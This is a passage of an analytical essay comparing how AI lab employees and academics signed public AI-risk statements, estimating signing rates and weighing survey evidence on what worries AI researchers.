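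Signers can also be more frightened than their signatures suggest. Jacob Coxon signed in July without comment. Fortune (2026) reports that after he resigned, he warned publicly that some people building AI think it could endanger human life by 2030. Two current Anthropic employees responded to his posts in agreement. Agreeing with him meant criticising their own company to a huge audience, so their colleagues' silence is even weaker evidence of disagreement than a missing name on the July statement.

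## How signing in the labs compares with signing in academia

Lab employees were a minority of those who signed the 2023 extinction statement. The fullest copy of the list names about 385 academics, more than three times the 108 signers from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Few professors report to a manager at an AI company, so if they signed as readily as lab employees did, company loyalty would be a poor explanation for the lab employees' signatures.

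### Academics on the extinction statement

The table counts people whose main post was at a university or public research institute, including retired professors. People with joint posts again count towards the lab. The numbers are approximate because some signers gave the Center for AI Safety their title but not their subject.

| Signers visible in October 2024 | Number |
|---|---|
| Academics listed as AI scientists | about 160 |
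| Other computer scientists at universities | about 15 |
| Academics in other fields | about 210 |
| Staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind | 108 |

More than half the academics who signed work outside AI and computer science. They include about 25 philosophers, about 20 physicists and astronomers, and a professor of art. A philosopher can judge whether an argument about AI is coherent, but she probably has little direct evidence of what the systems can do. The academics in AI and computer science, about 175 people, are the better comparison for lab researchers.

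Academic signers come from many more places than the labs' signers do. At least five worked in mainland China, and others in South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and Poland. A signature from Tsinghua University in Beijing is hard to attribute to the influence of friends and colleagues in San Francisco, which may explain why lab employees there worry.

### Why academics have no signing rate

A lab has a headcount, but nobody knows how many academics could have signed. "AI academics" might mean professors of machine learning, everyone who publishes on AI, or every doctoral student who trains a model.

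*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) found no ready list of AI researchers to survey, so it collected 165,226 names from AI papers posted to an online archive between January 2020 and February 2024. About three-quarters of the people who answered the survey worked at universities or research organisations. If that holds for everyone on the list, the 160 academic AI scientists who signed the extinction statement are about 0.1% of their field, compared with 3.4% of staff at the three labs.

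That comparison is unfair to the academics, because the list largely excludes junior ones. Nearly all the university signers are professors, and no one is listed as a doctoral student, although students write a large share of AI papers. At OpenAI, by contrast, an ordinary engineer could appear as a "Member of Technical Staff".

Counting only professors in a few departments makes the two groups more alike. The visible list includes these serving computer science professors at three universities:

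- University of California, Berkeley: Anca Dragan, Stuart Russell, Dawn Song and Jacob Steinhardt.
- University of Toronto: David Duvenaud, Roger Grosse, Chris Maddison, Sheila McIlraith and Florian Shkurti.
- Stanford University: Mehran Sahami and Diyi Yang.

That makes 11 people. (Grosse also worked at Anthropic, and is counted there in the table above.) If each of the three departments had 50 to 100 professors, 4% to 7% of them signed. OpenAI's rate was 5.8%, which the departments would match if they had 190 professors in total.

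So the professors may have signed about as readily as OpenAI's staff, but this estimate is sensitive to small changes in the count. Two more signers at Stanford would raise the combined rate by almost a fifth. The choice of universities matters even more. Berkeley is home to Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI, which works on AI safety, and Toronto was Geoffrey Hinton's university. Carnegie Mellon has one of the largest computer science faculties in the world, but only two of its computer scientists are on the visible list. Including Carnegie Mellon would lower the academic rate considerably.

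OpenAI's headcount also includes recruiters, lawyers and salespeople, whereas a department's professors are all researchers. A fairer lab rate would be the share of OpenAI's senior researchers who signed, but the company has not published how many senior researchers it employed.

Academics also heard about the statement differently from lab employees. Lab employees share an office and a chat system, so a few enthusiasts can tell many colleagues in an afternoon. Academics have no common employer, and the order of the names suggests that many of them heard through their field or department. Several physicists appear almost in a row, as do several psychologists, and most of the Toronto signers are close together. The organisers may have emailed one field at a time, or early signers may have told their colleagues. The organisers may also have sorted the list this way. If invitations did spread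 by field or department, a department with no signers may be one that nobody contacted.

### What professors risk and gain

A tenured professor can sign a letter about AI with little fear for her job. Her university probably has no view on extinction, and she has no unvested shares to lose. About 15 of the 160 academic AI scientists had retired, so they had even less to fear.

Younger academics risk more by signing. Most assistant professors still need senior colleagues to support them for tenure, and some of those colleagues probably thought that talk of extinction was science fiction. Academics also depend heavily on their reputations, and they may want research money, computing power or jobs for their students from the companies they would be warning about. These risks evidently didn't deter everyone, since about 35 of the 160 AI scientists who signed were assistant professors.

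Signing can also bring a professor invitations from journalists and governments, and public concern about AI risk may bring grants to people who study it. These rewards could have swayed the safety researchers on the list, but a professor of computer vision seems to have had little to gain.

The risk of signing depends much more on the letter for lab employees than for professors. An OpenAI researcher risked little by signing the extinction statement, which her chief executive had also signed. If the letter had criticised OpenAI, she would have had to consider her equity, her confidentiality agreement and, until 2024, the non-disparagement agreement she would face on leaving. A professor would take roughly the same risk by signing either letter.

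Professors who signed the March 2023 pause letter were asking other people to stop work, while lab employees would have been asking their own companies to stop. This helps explain why the letter's prominent signatories included many professors but hardly anyone from the labs.

Professors are therefore likely to be more willing to sign strong demands than equally worried lab employees. Comparing the two groups on such a letter would make lab employees look less worried than they are. The extinction statement is a fairer test because it made no demands of either group.

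A professor's signature has a different weakness as evidence. Most professors have never used an unreleased model or seen a lab's internal safety tests, so they know less about how quickly the technology is improving. But they can explain their reasons in public. Anyone who wants to know what Russell thinks about AI can read his work, so his signature adds little. A lab employee whose reasons depend on confidential results may be able to share little beyond her signature.

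### What pause-letter signers said about extinction

Interviews with signers of the pause letter show that a professor's signature can match her main concern only loosely. Struckman and Kupiec wrote to the first hundred signatories whose email addresses were public, and to nearly all the early signatories at MIT. Respondents lived on five continents. Most of those named in the study were academics, including several retired ones, and others were executives and software developers. In the weeks before publication, the Future of Life Institute had personally invited hundreds of researchers and industry figures to sign, which means many early signers did not find the letter by chance.

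The study reports that "a few" signatories shared the letter's focus on existential risk, without giving a number, while many more were preoccupied with present problems. James Koppel, who trains software engineers, was the clearest exception. He argued that even a 1% chance of AI wiping out humanity would be reason enough not to develop it.

Most interviewees mentioned job losses. Others feared convincing misinformation, voice-cloning fraud, or a few companies becoming more powerful than most countries. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics in Bristol, was angry about the treatment of content moderators in Kenya and called the release of poorly understood systems "just bad engineering".

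At least six of the people who spoke or wrote to the students also signed the extinction statement: Andrew Barto, Phillip Isola, Steve Petersen, Benjamin Rosman, Alessandro Saffiotti and Moshe Vardi. Vardi had told the students in April 2023 that "doomsday is not upon us", and that he wasn't saying whether it was coming. He wanted people to deal with the "clear and present danger" first. Koppel, whose greatest worry was extinction, is not on the public list, perhaps because the organisers published only names they considered notable.

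Vardi may have changed his mind after the interview, but he could have signed without doing so, because someone can think that society should work on preventing extinction while worrying more about phishing emails and unemployment. Six people are too few to show how common this was among the 385 academics, but their answers are a reason not to assume that extinction was the main worry of everyone who signed a sentence about it, at a university or at a lab.

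The nearest equivalent for lab employees is the comments on *Pacing the Frontier*. Those signers wrote much more about losing control of AI than about misinformation or jobs. That may be because lab employees worry about different things, or because they were commenting on a statement about automated AI research, whereas the students had asked open questions about what made people nervous.

### Professors for and against SB 1047

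On 7 August 2024, a month before the lab employees' letter, four professors also wrote to California's leaders, urging them to support SB 1047. They called the bill "the bare minimum for effective regulation" in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024). Yoshua Bengio, Hinton and Russell are computer scientists, and Lawrence Lessig teaches law at Harvard.

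The professors thought that catastrophic risks might emerge within years, and that nobody could be sure of their nature or timing. They told people who dismissed these dangers as science fiction that companies should then have no objection to being accountable for them. They pointed out that the bill required no licence and let companies assess their own risks. They also strongly endorsed its protections for whistleblowers, relying partly on lab employees' accounts of "reckless" development.

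Other academics signed the petition for a veto. Of the 228 signatures on the *Open Letter*, about 20 came from people at universities, including nine professors and eight students. Three of the professors, Ion Stoica, Joseph Gonzalez and Matei Zaharia, worked at Berkeley, like Russell. Yann LeCun and Julian Togelius were at New York University.

Their messages to the governor were mostly about research. Gonzalez wrote that the bill would kill the development of open-source models, which he considered essential for AI research, including safety research. Surya Ganguli of Stanford wanted the state to regulate uses of AI without making people afraid to release models. William Wang of the University of California, Santa Barbara, thought the bill would take resources away from teaching and research at the university's campuses.

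Professors have interests in AI policy too, so they aren't disinterested judges of the bill. Academics often study models that companies have given away, and their research would have suffered if the law had discouraged companies from doing so, even though no university department could have afforded to train a model expensive enough for the bill to cover. That is also a reasonable objection to the bill.

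The supporters' letter was a joint letter from four prominent people, whereas the petition was open to anyone, so the count of four professors for the bill and nine against it doesn't measure academic opinion. For the same reason, the 113 or more signatures on the lab employees' letter don't show that employees supported the bill more than professors did.

Three of the four professors who supported the bill had signed the extinction statement, and none of the nine who opposed it appears on the statement's visible list of signatories. In this small group, then, views on the bill matched views on extinction risk quite well. They matched less well among the companies, which, unlike the professors, would have had to pay to comply with the bill.

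### The economists' letter

On 13 July 2026, two weeks before *Pacing the Frontier*, economists and AI researchers published the statement "We Must Act Now". The organisers were Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford, Ajay Agrawal of Toronto, Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia and Tom Cunningham of METR, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026). More than 200 people had signed at launch, including 16 Nobel laureates. Two days later the total was nearly 2,000, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026).

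The letter has only four sentences. Its signers believe that AI "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years", and that it could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in much less time. They mention large-scale job losses and major gains in living standards. They ask leaders to "build the incentives, guardrails, and institutions" to make AI complement people and benefit society (Associated Press, 2026). They also want more research on AI's economic effects, but they don't ask anyone to slow down.

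The 2,000 signatures on "We Must Act Now" shouldn't be compared with the 1,273 that *Pacing the Frontier* had after two days, because there are far more economists than employees of frontier labs and the letters are about different dangers. An economist could sign "We Must Act Now" because she expected mass unemployment, even if she thought the idea of human extinction absurd. The Next Web's *200 economists just admitted they can’t see* reported that LeCun signed it, although he had dismissed concerns about existential risk. Bengio, who fears extinction, also signed.

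The letter also has signers from outside academia. The Next Web found the chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic among them, along with the technology investors Eric Schmidt and Reid Hoffman. The letter does show that many people outside the labs expect AI to advance very quickly. Lab employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* are therefore not alone in that expectation, even if they know more about what is driving the advances.

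### People who move between universities and labs

Some people belong to both groups. Dragan and Song are two of Berkeley's four signers in the comparison above. By July 2026 Dragan led safety work at Google and Song was at Meta, and both signed *Pacing the Frontier*. Of the 385 or so academics on the 2023 list, they appear to be the only two who signed the 2026 statement by name as lab employees on its first evening.

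Counting the 2023 signatories by their later employers would halve Berkeley's total and raise Meta's from two to three. Both counts are valid, but someone comparing the groups across the two statements could mistake a change of job for a change of opinion. Academics who stayed at universities couldn't sign the 2026 statement, so the lists can't show whether they had become more worried.

Joint posts raise the same problem within a single year. Five people on the 2023 list worked for both a university and a lab: Grosse and Samuel Bowman at Anthropic, and Elad Hazan, David Silver and Karl Tuyls at Google DeepMind. Counting Grosse and Bowman as academics would lower Anthropic's signing rate from 9.4% to 8.1%. By 2026, Bowman gave only Anthropic as his employer.

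Other signatories are even harder to classify as academics or lab employees. The extinction statement lists Hinton as an emeritus professor, although he had just left Google, and in 2024 he signed both the professors' letter on SB 1047 and the lab employees' letter. Isola, an MIT professor, once spent a year at OpenAI as a visiting researcher. Korinek signed the extinction statement as an economics professor, but was on leave from his university to work at Anthropic when he helped organise "We Must Act Now".

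Researchers moving from academia to labs can also change the signing rates without anyone changing their mind. Suppose a university department and a lab each have 100 researchers, and 10 in each are very worried about AI. If the lab hires five of the worried professors to work on safety, about 5% of the remaining professors are very worried, compared with 14% of the lab's researchers, a share almost three times as high. Labs hire academics for safety work, as Dragan's job shows, but they hire many more people to build models, and some of those may be less worried than the colleagues they leave behind.

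### What a survey found

A survey avoids some of these problems because both groups answer the same questions. O'Donovan and colleagues received 4,260 responses in June and July 2024 to what they believe is the largest survey of AI researchers so far. Asked what one thing worried them most about AI, only 3.4% of respondents named existential risk, far fewer than named malicious use or misinformation. O'Donovan and colleagues report no difference between industry and academia on that answer. Researchers in firms were more likely than others to think that the public worries too much about AI's risks, and to name hype (7%, compared with 4%) or jobs (9%, compared with 7%) as their main worry. These results don't support the idea that people in industry fear extinction more than academics do, which the labs' higher signing rate might suggest.

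But the survey is consistent with the signatures. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* answers "our survey suggests not", which goes too far, because people can be concerned about something that isn't their greatest worry. Vardi could have answered "misinformation" and still signed the extinction statement. 3.4% of the 165,226 authors would be about 5,600 people, many times the number of AI researchers who signed.

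The industry respondents were also a much broader group than lab employees, working for firms of all kinds around the world. Respondents who thought artificial general intelligence was inevitable were more likely to name existential risk or the problem of aligning AI (5%, compared with 1% of those who didn't). Many people at frontier labs expect to build such systems, so lab staff may well be more worried than the average industry researcher. Only 7.6% of the researchers who received the survey responded, and they may not be typical of the rest.

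Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* found that AI experts at universities were much more likely than those in industry to lack confidence that companies would use AI responsibly. A professor and a lab engineer who are equally afraid of AI may sign different letters because the professor is less willing to leave the problem to the companies.
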